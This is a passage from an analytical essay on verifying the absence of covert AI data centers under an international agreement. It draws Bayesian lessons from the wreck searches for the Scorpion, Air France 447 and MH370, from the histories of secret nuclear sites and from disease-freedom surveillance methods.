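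The wreck of the Scorpion lay within 260 yards (about 240 meters) of the cell with the highest prior on the search map. The Navy still didn't find it until the end of October, about five months after the loss. The most likely cell on a map can still have only a small share of the total probability.

One such success is weak evidence that maps based on expert opinion are usually this accurate. Analysts can measure the distance between the map's peak and the wreck only if someone finds the wreck, and searches that use a bad map are less likely to find it.

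### Air France 447

Air France Flight 447 crashed in the Atlantic on June 1, 2009, on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people aboard. It had been sending its position every ten minutes. The BEA, the French agency that investigates air accidents, used the time of the plane's last messages to calculate that the wreck had to be within 40 nautical miles (74 kilometers) of the last known position. That left about 17,000 square kilometers of ocean to search, some of it more than 4 kilometers deep.

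Searchers failed to find the wreck in 2009 and again in 2010. In July 2010 the BEA asked a group that included Stone, by then a veteran of such searches, to make a new map using all the evidence. Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014), in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, explain how they did it. Their prior combined three maps:

- One, with a weight of 35%, spread the probability evenly over the circle.
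- Another, also with 35%, came from nine earlier accidents in which a crew lost control at cruising altitude. All nine planes had come down within 20 nautical miles of where the trouble began, so this map put most of the probability near the center.
- The last, with 30%, traced the drift of recovered bodies backward to possible crash sites. It got less weight because the ocean currents on the day of the crash were so uncertain.

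The team then lowered the probability of each place that a failed search had covered. The table shows the detection probabilities they assumed.

| Failed search | Chance of detecting a wreck in the area covered |
|---|---|
| Planes and ships looking for floating debris, June 1–6, 2009 | At most 30% |
| Ships listening for the flight recorders' beacons, June–July 2009 | 77% |
| Sonar, August 2009 | 90% |
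| Sonar, April–May 2010 | 90% |

The first figure is low because the planes and ships took almost six days to find any debris. The team calculated that an effective search should have found some sooner, so they assumed a 70% chance that the search had been ineffective for unknown reasons. This was probably sensible, but they chose the 70% figure after seeing the result. A verifier should set such allowances before a search, because an analyst who sets them afterward can explain away any null result.

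The search for the beacons was more misleading. Each of the plane's two flight recorders carried a beacon that should have sent out sound signals for about 40 days after touching water. Two ships listened for 31 days along the flight path and heard nothing. In August the BEA sent a sonar ship to an area where the ships hadn't listened. In 2010 the search moved to a rectangle north and west of the last known position. A group of oceanographers had calculated this rectangle from drifting debris and bodies and described it as a 95% confidence zone. The searchers found nothing there, then extended the search to the south and west and again found nothing.

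All that time, the wreck was near the center of the circle, in an area the ships had thoroughly covered while listening for the beacons. *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014) points out that if searchers had ruled out that area, they would never have found the plane.

### The chance that both beacons were dead

Stone and colleagues estimated that the ships' sensors had a 90% chance of detecting a working beacon within 1,730 meters. Data from earlier crashes gave each beacon an 80% chance of surviving. If the two beacons survived or failed independently, the chance of detecting at least one would be 92%. If they were so close together that they always survived or failed together, it would be 72%. The team gave the second case three times as much weight as the first, which produced the 77% detection probability in the table.

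The same assumptions give a 16% chance that both beacons failed. The ships had a 23% chance of hearing nothing from a wreck within range, and dead beacons account for 16 percentage points of that. If the wreck was in the area the ships had covered, hearing nothing raised the chance that neither beacon had ever worked from 16% to about 70%.

In an invented example, the prior gives a 60% chance that the wreck is in the area covered by the listening search, which finds nothing. Sonar then covers areas holding half of the remaining 40%, with a 90% chance of detecting the wreck if it is there, and also finds nothing.

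| Assumption about the listening search | Chance that it misses a wreck in its area | Probability that the wreck is there |
|---|---|---|
| It cleared the area | 0% | 0% |
| A beacon was working, and the sensors miss 10% | 10% | 21% |
| The beacons may have failed | 23% | 39% |
| Both beacons failed | 100% | 73% |

The team had doubts about the beacons, so they made a second map that assumed both had failed. This map moved probability back to the center of the circle, and the wreck turned out to be in one of its high-probability areas. The BEA received the analysis in January 2011, started a new search near the center and found the wreck on April 3, after about a week. It later recovered one of the beacons, which made no sound even when connected to a fully charged battery.

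Stone and colleagues later wrote that they should have calculated the probabilities of beacon failure and of the wreck's location together. This matters most where ships passed the same place more than once. By their description, they multiplied the miss probability by 23% for every path within range, so the chance of missing a wreck near two paths would have come out at about 5%. But a beacon that was dead on the first pass would also be dead on the second, so the chance of missing the wreck both times was about 17%. In the example, that change alone would raise the probability that the wreck was in the area from 13% to 31%.

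They also believe the lack of a Bayesian analysis in 2010 delayed the discovery by up to a year. This is plausible, but *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* questions whether a Bayesian analysis of the drift data alone would have changed the search area. Allowing for the possibility that the beacons had failed and using the record of earlier crashes probably mattered more than applying Bayes' theorem.

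A verifier can make the same mistake with any search method that relies on the target producing a signal, for example by checking utility records when the owner generates power on site. Before treating a failed search as evidence that there is no data center, the verifier should estimate the chance that a hidden one would produce no signal.

### Malaysia Airlines 370

Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 (MH370) left Kuala Lumpur for Beijing on March 8, 2014, with 239 people aboard. It turned back, passed the northern tip of Sumatra and flew on for about six hours after the last radar contact, exchanging automatic signals with a communications satellite. The timing of each signal gave the plane's distance from the satellite, which placed the plane somewhere on a long arc across the Earth's surface. The arc from the last signal, known as the seventh arc, runs through the southern Indian Ocean.

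Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group simulated flight paths that fit the signals from MH370 and tested the method on earlier flights. By November 2015, it estimated that the plane was ten times as likely to have crossed the seventh arc near 38°S as near 36°S. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *The Operational Search for MH370* (2017), describes how the underwater search followed maps of these probabilities as they changed. Between October 2014 and January 2017, ships covered more than 120,000 square kilometers of seabed with sonar.

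The ATSB gave different parts of the seabed different detection probabilities:

- more than 95% where the sonar images were good
- about 70% where rocks or rough ground could hide debris
- zero where there were gaps in the images.

In the most important part of the area, gaps made up only 0.2% and difficult ground 1%. If the detection probability in good images was exactly 95%, the overall probability there was about 94.6%, so filling the gaps would hardly have improved it. The overall probability depends almost entirely on whether the 95% figure is right.

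The evidence for that figure is fairly good. Every sonar system had to find five targets on a test range before the search, although the range was only 650 meters deep and parts of the search area were nearly 6,000 meters deep. In the search area, the sonar picked up four shipwrecks that nobody was looking for. Test runs over one of them showed that the sonar could detect low-lying debris spread over an area 200 meters across. The debris of Air France 447 covered about 600 by 200 meters.

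ATSB's *MH370* (2016), the record of a three-day expert review, explains how the failed search changed the map of the plane's probable location. By then, ships had covered more than 85% of the most probable flight paths, at over 95% confidence. If those two figures are treated as exact and the map was right, the search had an 81% chance of finding the plane. Its failure raised the probability that the plane was outside the searched area from 15% to 78%.

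The experts also had to revise their beliefs about how the plane had flown. They had started by treating five autopilot settings as equally likely, and the satellite data favored two that led to the southern part of the arc. When the search found nothing there, the other three settings became more likely, and so did a crash site farther north.

The debris also suggested a crash site farther north. A piece of the wing washed up on the island of La Réunion in July 2015, and more pieces later turned up in Africa. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, simulated how debris would drift from different points on the arc. Debris from south of 39°S would probably have reached Australia, but nobody found any there. That null result deserves some weight because volunteers carried out 387 beach clean-ups in Western Australia in the 13 months after the crash.

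CSIRO also argued against a crash between 32°S and 25°S, partly because planes and ships would probably have spotted the floating debris in March and April 2014. That reason is less convincing, because the search for Air France 447 took six days to find anything, even with a good last position. Planes did not begin searching the southern Indian Ocean for MH370 until ten days after it disappeared, and they had a far larger area to cover. The late arrival of debris in Africa is better evidence against that part of the arc.

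The experts recommended searching another 25,000 square kilometers, roughly between 33°S and 36°S. They concluded that this would "exhaust all prospective areas for the presence of MH370". But Australia, Malaysia and China had already agreed to stop after 120,000 square kilometers unless credible new evidence pointed to a specific location, and they suspended the search in January 2017.

In its final report that October, the ATSB wrote that it was better understood than ever where the plane might be. This was reasonable, since the search had ruled out most of the most likely places. But the ATSB's own map had favored those places. The ATSB's *MH370 search overview* states that the agency's formal role ended with that report.

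### The searches since 2018

Malaysia then hired Ocean Infinity, a marine robotics company, which would be paid only if it found the plane. In 2018 the company searched the area the experts had recommended and continued north along the arc, but found nothing. It searched more than 112,000 square kilometers in total, over four times what the experts had asked for, according to *Ocean Infinity's search for MH370 due to resume on December 6* (Gartland, 2026).

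It tried again in March 2025, stopped after a few weeks because of the season and other contracts, and resumed at the end of the year. That search ended on January 23, 2026, again without finding the wreck. AFP's *New hunt for flight MH370 ends with no clues to 12-year mystery* (2026) reports that the search covered about 15,000 square kilometers, but that seems to be the size of the whole target area. ABC News' *Malaysia extends search for MH370 for another year, keeping families' hopes alive* (2026) gives the same figure for the new site and says almost 7,429 square kilometers remained to be searched. The company will receive $70 million if it finds the wreck.

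Ocean Infinity resumed its search for MH370 on December 6, 2026. Xinhua's *Malaysia confirms resumption of search for MH370 wreckage* (2026) reports that the company plans to search for 60 days, spread over a longer period, under a contract that runs through June 2027. Malaysia's transport ministry again describes the target area as the one with the highest probability of containing the plane, which can be true even if that probability is now low.

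### When to doubt the map

After each failure, the analysts moved probability from the places they had searched to other places on the map. But repeated failure is also evidence that the map is wrong. The formula for a null result applies here too, with "the map is right" in place of "a hidden site exists". This assumes that the searches could not have succeeded if the map was wrong.

The table starts with 95% confidence in the map. The 81% for the Australian search comes from the ATSB's figures, but the chances for the later searches are invented.

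| Search | Chance of success if the map is right | Probability that the map is right, after failure |
|---|---|---|
| Before any search | – | 95% |
| Australian-led, 2014–2017 | 81% | 79% |
| Ocean Infinity, 2018 | 80% | 42% |
| Ocean Infinity, 2025–January 2026 | 30% | 34% |

An analyst who began with 99% confidence would still have 73% at the end, so people can reasonably disagree about whether to keep trusting the map. But an analyst who began at 100% would stay at 100% however many searches failed. Stone and colleagues took that risk with Air France 447 when they treated it as certain that the wreck was within 40 nautical miles of the last position. If that had been wrong, no number of failed searches could have moved any probability outside the circle.

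The map could be wrong in several ways. Gartland reports that some investigators doubt the satellite data, and a few aren't convinced that the plane reached the southern Indian Ocean. Others accept the data but question what analysts have deduced from it. The debris makes a crash somewhere in the Indian Ocean hard to dispute, so most of the doubt should probably concern details such as how the plane flew after its last turn and how far from the arc it came down.

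The rival proposals are spread over a long stretch of ocean. One group of independent investigators favors a point near 34°S. The main part of their area has been searched twice, but the current search includes an extension to the west. The oceanographer Charitha Pattiaratchi and the debris hunter Blaine Gibson favor 32.5°S and want searchers to look farther from the arc, in an area that extends as far north as 28.3°S. The engineer Richard Godfrey uses records of amateur radio signals and now proposes a point near 29°S, after suggesting 33°S and then 30.6°S.

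It is reasonable to change a prediction when new evidence arrives, but each failed prediction should also lower confidence in the method that produced it. Otherwise the method can never be shown to be wrong, because there will always be another place to look. For example, if an intelligence service names a suspicious building, inspectors find it empty, and the service then names another, the verifier should trust the new tip less unless there was a good reason for the mistake.

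### Where the comparison breaks down

The Scorpion and the two planes certainly existed, but a hidden data center may not, and the main effect of a failed search is usually to raise the probability that there isn't one. A verifier who assumes, like a wreck hunter, that the target exists will become too suspicious and treat each empty building as a sign that the site is better hidden.

Wrecks also stay where they are, so Ocean Infinity can still rule out stretches of seabed using sonar images that Australian contractors made ten years ago. But a building that was empty when inspectors visited could be full of chips a year later.

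The wrecks differ from a hidden data center most importantly in that nobody disguised them. The beacons on Air France 447 failed by accident, and Stone and colleagues could use earlier crashes to estimate how often that happens. Records of past accidents cannot be used to estimate how likely a deliberate disguise is to work.

A data center is, however, easier to find than a wreck in one respect. The beacons of Air France 447 would have stopped transmitting after about 40 days even if they had worked. A data center needs power and cooling for as long as it runs, and people have to build, supply and repair it, so a verifier that misses it one year may still find it the next.

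## Adding up the chances of detection over a project's life

Analysts can combine the chances of finding a data center in successive years by using hazard rates, which are also used to study machine failures and human lifespans. The hazard rate for a period is the chance that the verifier discovers the project in that period, given that it has not already done so.

If the hazard rates for n years are h₁ to hₙ, the project is still secret at the end only if it gets through every year:

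probability of staying hidden = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₙ)

The survival formula multiplies together the probabilities of escaping detection in each year. Suppose a project has a hazard rate of 15% a year during two years of construction and 10% a year during three years of operation. The probability that it stays hidden is 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 53%, which leaves a 47% chance of discovery within five years. Adding up the yearly rates would give 60%, which is too high because it counts the chance of discovery in the fifth year even for projects already discovered in the second.

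Analysts can use the 47% to update a prior, like any other detection probability. Five years without a discovery would lower a 10% prior to 5.5%, assuming that the project, if it exists, started five years ago. A project that started last year has faced only a 15% chance of discovery so far. If analysts spread the 10% prior evenly over the five possible starting years, it falls only to 6.9%.

A low annual chance of detection takes a long time to add up. At a constant 10% a year, the chance that a project has been discovered reaches 50% after about six and a half years and 95% after about 28 years. At 20% a year, these times fall to about three years and 13 years.

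### What gives a project away at each stage

| Stage | Possible signs | How the risk changes over time |
|---|---|---|
| Chip diversion | Missing stock, shell companies, false customs papers | Highest while the chips are moving, but records last for years |
| Construction | Cleared land, cranes, contractors, orders for cooling equipment | Mostly ends with the building work |
| Power connection | New lines, a substation or generators | The digging ends, but the equipment stays |
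| Staffing | Defectors, gossip, engineers who drop out of public life | Grows with the number of people who know |
| Operation | Waste heat, a steady electrical load, fuel deliveries | Continues for as long as the site runs |
| Chip replacement | New purchases, repairs, discarded hardware | Returns every few years |

Each year's hazard rate combines the chances of detection from all the signs present that year. If satellites have an 8% chance of detecting the construction, contractors a 5% chance of talking and equipment orders a 3% chance of attracting attention, the combined chance of detection is 1 − 0.92 × 0.95 × 0.97, or about 15%. This assumes that the three channels fail independently, but a careful owner would try to make them all fail together.

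A state can reduce its risk of detection at the diversion stage by taking only a small share of the chips. The National Academies' 2005 study *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* calculates that if inspectors can estimate a 100-ton stock of nuclear material to within 2 tons, a state that hides 0.4 tons, a fifth of that margin, has a 94% chance of passing the accounting check. If inspectors could count the world's roughly 20 million AI chips to within 1%, a state could hide about 40,000 with the same chance of passing.

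Records can still reveal a diversion years later. C4ADS (2026) published its list of diverted shipments in September 2026, and some of those shipments dated from as early as 2023. But evidence that chips are missing doesn't show where they are.

Construction may be the best time to detect a large site, since the work is visible from above until the roof is on. Analysts can still go back through old satellite images later if something else draws their attention to the site. An owner can avoid most of this risk by moving into an existing factory with a large power supply, because the remaining work is then mostly indoors.

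The risk from staff works differently because every additional person can talk. If each of n people independently has a chance q of exposing the project in a given year:

hazard rate from staff = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q at 0.1%, a staff of 30 gives a hazard rate of 3% a year, and a staff of 300 gives 26%. South Africa's secret bomb program provides a rough check on q. The National Academies report that the program employed about 1,000 people in all, but never more than 300 at once. Over ten years, that comes to at most 3,000 person-years. No worker publicly revealed the bombs before President de Klerk did in 1993, so the rule of three puts the upper limit on q at about 0.1% or somewhat higher. One program is weak evidence, and a worker could have told a foreign government without the public learning of it.

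A data center might need only a few dozen operators. The researchers who use it could work elsewhere without knowing its location, so far fewer people may be able to lead inspectors to the building than know about the project. A tip from a researcher would raise the verifier's suspicion without revealing the location.

Replacing chips means diverting new ones, which risks detection again. IFP, a Washington think tank, writes that earlier generations of AI chips were used to train leading models for roughly four years. The owner of a project that had to last a decade would therefore probably want new chips once or twice, and by then the agreement might require every chip to be tracked from the factory. The owner could instead store spares from the start and keep using old hardware, but the project would fall further behind, and a larger initial diversion is easier to notice.

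### How long secret nuclear sites stayed hidden

Nuclear programs offer the closest historical evidence for hazard rates. Some of the starting dates below are estimates from satellite images, and others come from later government statements.

| Site | Work began | Exposed | Time hidden | How outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz enrichment plant, Iran | About 2000 | August 2002 | 2 years | An Iranian opposition group announced it |
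| Fordow enrichment plant, Iran | 2006 or earlier | September 2009 | At least 3 years | Western intelligence found it, and Iran admitted it days before they went public |
| Al Kibar reactor, Syria | About 2001 | Spring 2007 | 6 years | Israel obtained photographs from inside the building |
| Yongbyon enrichment hall, North Korea | April 2009 | November 2010 | 19 months | North Korea showed it to visiting American scientists |
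| Kangson, suspected enrichment plant, North Korea | About 2002 | 2018 | 16 years | Researchers and journalists identified it, with leads from officials |

In at least three of the five cases, people rather than satellites provided the decisive information. Syria had put plain walls and a flat roof around its reactor, so the building looked ordinary from above. North Korea installed its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, in an existing building at a nuclear complex that American satellites had watched for decades.

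The five sites stayed hidden for a combined total of about 28.6 years. Dividing five discoveries by 28.6 years gives a hazard rate of about 17% a year. But that figure depends heavily on Kangson, and without that site the rate would be 32%.

A more serious problem is that the table includes only sites that someone found. A plant still secret after 20 years adds no discoveries, but it should add 20 years to the time at risk. One such plant would lower the estimate from 17% to 10%. This selection bias also favors short times to discovery, because a site that opened in 2015 can appear in the table only if someone has already exposed it.

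On the other hand, the public dates could understate the hazard rate for a verifier with good intelligence, because governments often know about a site long before the public does. American officials, for example, said they had been watching Fordow for years.

The starting date also depends on whether analysts are timing a building or a program. Iran began its centrifuge work in 1985, so the program was 17 years old when the opposition group exposed Natanz. According to the National Academies, public hints of the program had appeared since 1995. For an AI agreement, analysts should probably start counting when a state first diverts chips, although this will give a lower hazard rate than timing only the building.

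### Hidden stocks and hidden production

The 2005 study reached different conclusions about stocks of nuclear weapons than about the factories that make the material for them. A building the size of a house could hold hundreds of weapons, and a few people could look after them. Unless somebody talked, such a stock could stay secret for many years, "and perhaps several decades". The study estimated that Russia could probably hide enough material for several hundred weapons, and China enough for one or two dozen.

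Production is much harder to hide because it needs at least several hundred people, special equipment and a continuing supply of uranium. The National Academies reviewed the American record from the Soviet Union to Libya and found that in every known case the United States had learned of a weapons program well before it produced a bomb. They concluded that a secret program "very likely would not escape early detection", especially if the state had to declare its nuclear facilities and accept inspections. Iraq's program before 1991 supports this conclusion less well, because inspectors had missed much of it.

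Later events gave the conclusion mixed support. Foreign governments learned of Al Kibar before the reactor ran and of Fordow before it enriched any uranium. But North Korea had already finished the Yongbyon hall when it showed it to visitors, and it said the roughly 2,000 centrifuges inside were working. North Korea had expelled the inspectors the year before, so the cooperative conditions the study assumed were absent.

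A state can stockpile AI chips or run them. It could probably hide crated chips for years, because they give off no heat and need few staff, but they do no computing in storage. They also lose value as newer chips appear, whereas plutonium remains usable for thousands of years. Once the owner plugs the chips in, the site is more like a factory, since it gives off heat and needs more staff.

The nuclear hazard rates may not apply to data centers. A centrifuge plant that could make material for about ten bombs a year needs roughly 10,000 square meters and only 300 kilowatts. A data center with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 33 times as much power in a fifth of the space, which makes it easier to find by its heat. But enrichment leaves uranium particles that no ordinary factory would produce, while a secret data center looks like thousands of legal ones. It isn't clear which difference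 matters more for detection.

### When concealment improves faster than detection

Hazard rates can also change while an agreement is in force. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) simulates a ten-year race between technologies that help states build and hide nuclear weapons programs and technologies that help others detect them. AI could help both sides, for example by replacing scarce experts in a weapons program or scanning satellite images for signs of one.

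The model gives each set of technologies a score. Detection starts at 50 and concealment at 20. Concealment rises along an S-shaped curve toward a ceiling of 120, while detection improves in occasional jumps, because governments have tended to upgrade it only after a crisis. The chance of detecting an attempt depends on the gap between the scores:

detection probability = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + exp(0.4 × gap))

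The gap here is the concealment score minus the detection score. The probability of detection is 98% when the gap is −10 points, 55% when it is zero, and 12% when it is +10.

Allison and Herzog assume that states make one secret attempt every 20 years on average. Ordinary upgrades add 5 points to detection in year three and 4 in year seven. A more ambitious program adds 12 points in year one and 10 in each of years three and six, and also makes detection respond more sharply to the gap.

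| How fast concealment improves | Undetected attempts in ten years, ordinary upgrades | Undetected attempts in ten years, ambitious upgrades |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles in about three years | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Doubles in about two years | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Doubles in seven months | 0.40 | 0.39 |

An average of 0.40 undetected attempts means a 33% chance of at least one. In another version of the model, states make up to four times as many attempts once concealment is far ahead of detection. Under that assumption, the average in the fastest scenario rises to 1.44 with ordinary upgrades and 0.90 with ambitious ones.

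The bottom row follows almost directly from the chosen scores. Even ambitious upgrades raise detection only to 82, so concealment ends up well ahead if it has time to approach 120. The zero in the top row is also less reassuring than it looks, because under the model's formula concealment would overtake detection about four months after the ten years end. The model is best read as Allison and Herzog present it, as a way to structure the problem rather than a forecast.

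The model also gives the verifier only one chance to detect each attempt. If the 10% minimum applied every year, a project would face a 65% chance of discovery over a decade, so the simulation is too pessimistic about detecting long projects. But the assumed number of attempts may be too optimistic, because one argument for it counts only secret programs discovered since 1991, not any that are still secret.

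When concealment is improving quickly, upgrading detection two years earlier reduces the risk more than doubling the size of the upgrade does. This result seems likely to hold for other numbers too. The parties to an AI agreement would have a similar reason to pay for detection early, before states had moved their chips.

### The case for eventual discovery

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the scenario built around Plan A, relies on secret projects taking too long to be worth the risk. In one branch, China hides about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25% of the world's total. *Introducing Plan A* says that even a project with 1.5% of the world's computing power would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, the point at which AI systems rapidly improve themselves. The other side would keep searching throughout that time.

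Members of the group expect to be very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists, partly because of reliable lie detectors and ways of checking AI systems without revealing private data. They think discovery would be very likely even without these technologies, but are less sure. One participant in a discussion of Plan A put the chance that spies would uncover a project at over 70%, but only under a stricter policy in which governments dismantle the chip supply chain. He thought Plan A was more vulnerable because the owner of a secret AI could put it in charge of existing robots and factories. Under the stricter policy, the owner would have to build these to gain military power, and they would be hard to hide.

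Under the survival formula, a 70% chance of discovery within ten years requires a hazard rate of about 11% a year, and a 90% chance requires about 21%. The rate in the nuclear cases was 17%, or 10% with one long-hidden plant added. It is therefore reasonable to say that a decade-long project would probably be discovered, but calling discovery "very likely" assumes better detection than the record alone supports.

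The group's estimate that a covert project has less than a 10% chance of success also depends on how slow the project would be. At a hazard rate of 10%, the project would have a 35% chance of staying hidden for ten years. For its overall chance of success to be under 10%, its chance of making fast enough progress would have to be below 29%.

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement disputes the assumption about speed, arguing that researchers might discover an algorithm efficient enough to make modest hardware dangerous. Another replies that about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on a lot of computing power. Plan A also tries to slow research on algorithms, but it requires AI research to be public, so a covert project would learn of any breakthrough. Keeping research secret might not solve this if both governments still had access to it.

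This objection is serious because algorithms are much harder to monitor than buildings. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) makes the same point in favor of monitoring hardware, which takes up physical space. If a better algorithm cut a project's length from ten years to three, an annual hazard rate of 21% would give only a 50% chance of discovery before it finished. Better chips would also shorten the project.

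The lie detectors are another weak point. They would have to work on trained officials, and governments would have to let rivals test the people who know their secrets. Discovery also depends on judgment because, as one critic of the plan notes, someone has to decide whether a discrepancy in the chip count is an accounting error or a covert project.

### Discovery in time

A discovery protects the other parties only if it leaves them enough time to respond before the project has done its work. Nuclear inspectors call this timeliness. The International Atomic Energy Agency has traditionally aimed to detect a diversion of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within a month, because a state could turn either into a bomb within weeks. For natural or low-enriched uranium, which needs much more processing, the goal is a year.

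The table applies the same idea to the project in the first example, with a 15% chance of detection a year during two years of construction and 10% a year afterward. The last column assumes that governments need a year to confirm the discovery and stop the project.

| Operating time the project needs | Chance of discovery before it finishes | Chance of discovery at least a year before |
|---|---|---|
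| 6 months | 31% | 22% |
| 3 years | 47% | 41% |
| 10 years | 75% | 72% |

An analyst who reported only the chance of discovery within ten years of operation would give 75% for all three projects, even though the chance of stopping the shortest one is less than 25%.

Late discovery may be even less useful for AI than for nuclear weapons. Inspectors who find a reactor after it has run can still look for the plutonium, which somebody has to store and guard. A trained AI model is a file that its owner can copy to other sites before inspectors arrive. Running the model takes far fewer chips than training it, although a state that wanted to keep improving it would still need a large data center.

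A government that knows where a site is may still not know how much time it has. The National Academies recount that American intelligence identified China's uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou two years before the country's first nuclear test, in 1964. It judged that the plant would not be operating for another three years, but the plant supplied the uranium for that test.

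## Why repeated clean inspections add less and less

If an inspectorate searches a country every year and finds nothing, governments usually learn much less from the tenth clean inspection than from the first, though they may feel that ten are ten times as reassuring as one. How much less they learn depends on why an inspection might miss a site.

The table shows one example under four assumptions about what happens after the first inspection. An inspection here means one round of searching the whole country. The prior is 10%, and in every column the first inspection has a 50% chance of finding a hidden data center if one exists, so a clean result lowers the probability to 5.3%.

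| Clean inspections | Inspections are independent | Detection probability is unknown | 20% of possible sites are out of reach | New projects can start (1% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 5.3% | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| 2 | 2.7% | 3.6% | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| 5 | 0.35% | 1.8% | 2.2% | 1.3% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 1.0% | 2.2% | 1.0% |
| 20 | 0.00001% | 0.5% | 2.2% | 1.0% |

If the inspections are independent, each one halves the odds, so ten of them lower the odds from 1:9 to 1:9,216. The tenth halves the odds just as the first does, but it lowers the probability only from 0.02% to 0.01%, while the first lowers it by almost five percentage points. If finding a site were worth $1 billion, the first inspection would be worth $50 million and the tenth about $110,000.

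Few inspectorates could defend the independent column, which implies that 20 clean inspections leave about a one in 9 million chance of a hidden data center. Nobody knows their own methods well enough to claim that. Listner and colleagues rely on the same arithmetic when they multiply the miss probabilities of all the safeguards measures along a state's route to a weapon. This is correct only if the failure of one measure doesn't make the others more likely to fail.

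### When nobody knows how good the search is

The 50% is an estimate. An analyst with no test results might consider every detection probability between 0 and 1 equally likely, which also averages 50%. But the true value, whatever it is, applies to all ten inspections, so ten misses in a row are much less surprising than they would be if the probability were known to be 50%.

Their probability can be worked out without calculus. Give each inspection a random number between 0 and 1, and let it find the site if its number is below the detection probability, d. All ten inspections miss only if d is lower than all ten numbers. Since d is also equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, it has the same chance as each of the others of being the lowest of the eleven, which is 1/11. For n inspections:

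probability of n misses = 1/(n + 1)

If each inspection has exactly a 50% chance of detecting a hidden data center, the chance that ten inspections all miss it is 1 in 1,024. If that chance is instead 1 in 11, ten clean inspections lower the odds that a hidden data center exists only from 1:9 to 1:99, or from a probability of 10% to 1%.

Each clean inspection is evidence against a hidden site, but it is also evidence that the inspections would be bad at finding one. If a site has escaped nine inspections, it is probably one that this kind of inspection rarely finds. On average, a tenth inspection would have a 1/11, or 9%, chance of finding such a site, so a clean result lowers the probability that the site exists only from 1.1% to 1.0%.

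This does not mean that the search gets worse with every clean inspection. If no site exists, even good inspections will find nothing. Averaged over the possibilities that a site does and does not exist, the detection probability after ten clean inspections is still 49.6%. It is low only assuming a site exists, but that is the case in which detection matters.

Testing removes most of this uncertainty. If the verifier had first tried its search on 20 disguised sites and found ten, its best estimate of the detection rate would still be 50%, but it could practically rule out rates near zero. Ten clean inspections would then lower the probability of a hidden data center to about 0.05% instead of 1%. For a verifier who has never tested its methods, a test like this is probably a better use of money than an eleventh inspection.

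### Sites that no inspection would find

Some sites may be impossible to detect with the inspection method used. For example, inspectors who visit only surface buildings will never find a data center in a mine. In the third set of figures, 20% of possible hidden sites are undetectable. If the data center is at one of the other sites, each inspection has a 62.5% chance of finding it, which keeps the overall chance for the first inspection at 50%.

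The 10% prior then consists of 2% for a site out of reach and 8% for one within reach. The remaining 90% is the chance that there is no site. A clean inspection shrinks only the 8%, multiplying it by 0.375 each time. After n inspections:

posterior = (0.02 + 0.08 × 0.375ⁿ) / (0.90 + 0.02 + 0.08 × 0.375ⁿ)

As n grows, 0.375ⁿ goes to zero and the posterior approaches 0.02/0.92, or 2.2%. Hiding places nobody has thought of likewise keep the probability above some minimum, however large the search budget.

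After five clean inspections, the probability is within a tenth of a percentage point of the floor. To lower the floor to 1%, the verifier would have to reduce the share of sites that inspections can't reach from 20% to about 9%.

Repeated clean inspections also add less when they can all fail for the same reason. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the owner has a disguise that defeats the inspectors' method. If the owner has it and the inspectors use the same method every year, it will defeat them every year. The dead beacons of Air France 447 were a failure of this kind.

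Using several methods doesn't help if one disguise works against them all. Three independent methods that each find half of all sites would together miss 12.5%. If each site has a 20% chance of having a disguise that works against all three, they would together miss about 24%, even though each method alone still finds half.

### Old inspections lose their value

A clean inspection is evidence about the period before it, but the state may have started building the week after. Suppose that a state without a hidden data center has a 1% chance of starting one in any year, and that inspectors search once a year.

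Let q be the probability of a hidden site just before an inspection. A clean result divides the probability that there is no site by 1 − qd. During the following year, new projects multiply it by 1 − r, where r is the chance that one starts. The two changes cancel out when qd = r, so the probability before each inspection settles at:

q = r/d

With r at 1% and d at 50%, the probability is 2% just before each inspection and 1% just after. The starting prior no longer matters, so an analyst who began at 50% would end up at the same 1%. The floor from sites that inspectors can't reach, however, depends heavily on the starting prior.

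After ten years, another clean inspection no longer lowers the probability of a hidden data center, but it keeps that probability from rising. If inspections stopped, the probability would rise by about one percentage point a year and reach almost 6% after five years. Governments that look only at the yearly probability could easily conclude that inspections no longer achieve anything and cut the budget.

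These causes can combine. If 20% of sites are out of reach and new projects can start, the probability falls to 3.4% after four clean inspections. It then rises to 4.6% after ten and 6.9% after 20, because each year adds a small chance that a project has started where inspectors can't find it, and later inspections can't reduce that chance. A government could have good reason to be more worried after 20 clean inspections than after the first. This assumes that a project never ends and that nothing else exposes it.

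### How veterinarians show that a disease is absent

Animal health officials have a similar problem when they want to show that a country is free of a disease. They can't test every animal, many infected animals look healthy, and the infection can come back. In *Demonstrating freedom from disease using multiple complex data sources*, Martin, Cameron and Greiner (2007) published a way to combine several kinds of evidence into one probability that a country is disease-free. Before that, officials either ran a formal survey or made a qualitative judgment from their other evidence. According to *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*, the 2007 method is now the reference method for complex surveillance systems.

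The method starts with a scenario tree, which sets out everything that has to happen before an infection produces a positive test. Watkins, Martin and colleagues (2009), in *An evaluation of the sensitivity of acute flaccid paralysis surveillance*, drew one for polio in Australia. Most people with polio have no symptoms, so health services look for it by testing children who suddenly become paralyzed. To find an infection this way, several things have to go right:

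- the infected child becomes paralyzed, which happens in roughly 0.5% to 1% of infections
- a doctor reports the case
- someone collects two stool samples in time, which happened in only 29% of reported cases
- the laboratory detects the virus, as it does about 97% of the time.

The tree has separate branches for each state and age group, because the chances differ. Multiplying the probabilities along each branch and adding up the branches gives s, the chance that a randomly chosen person would produce a positive test. For a population of N people, the chance of at least one positive test is:

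system sensitivity = 1 − (1 − s)ᴺ

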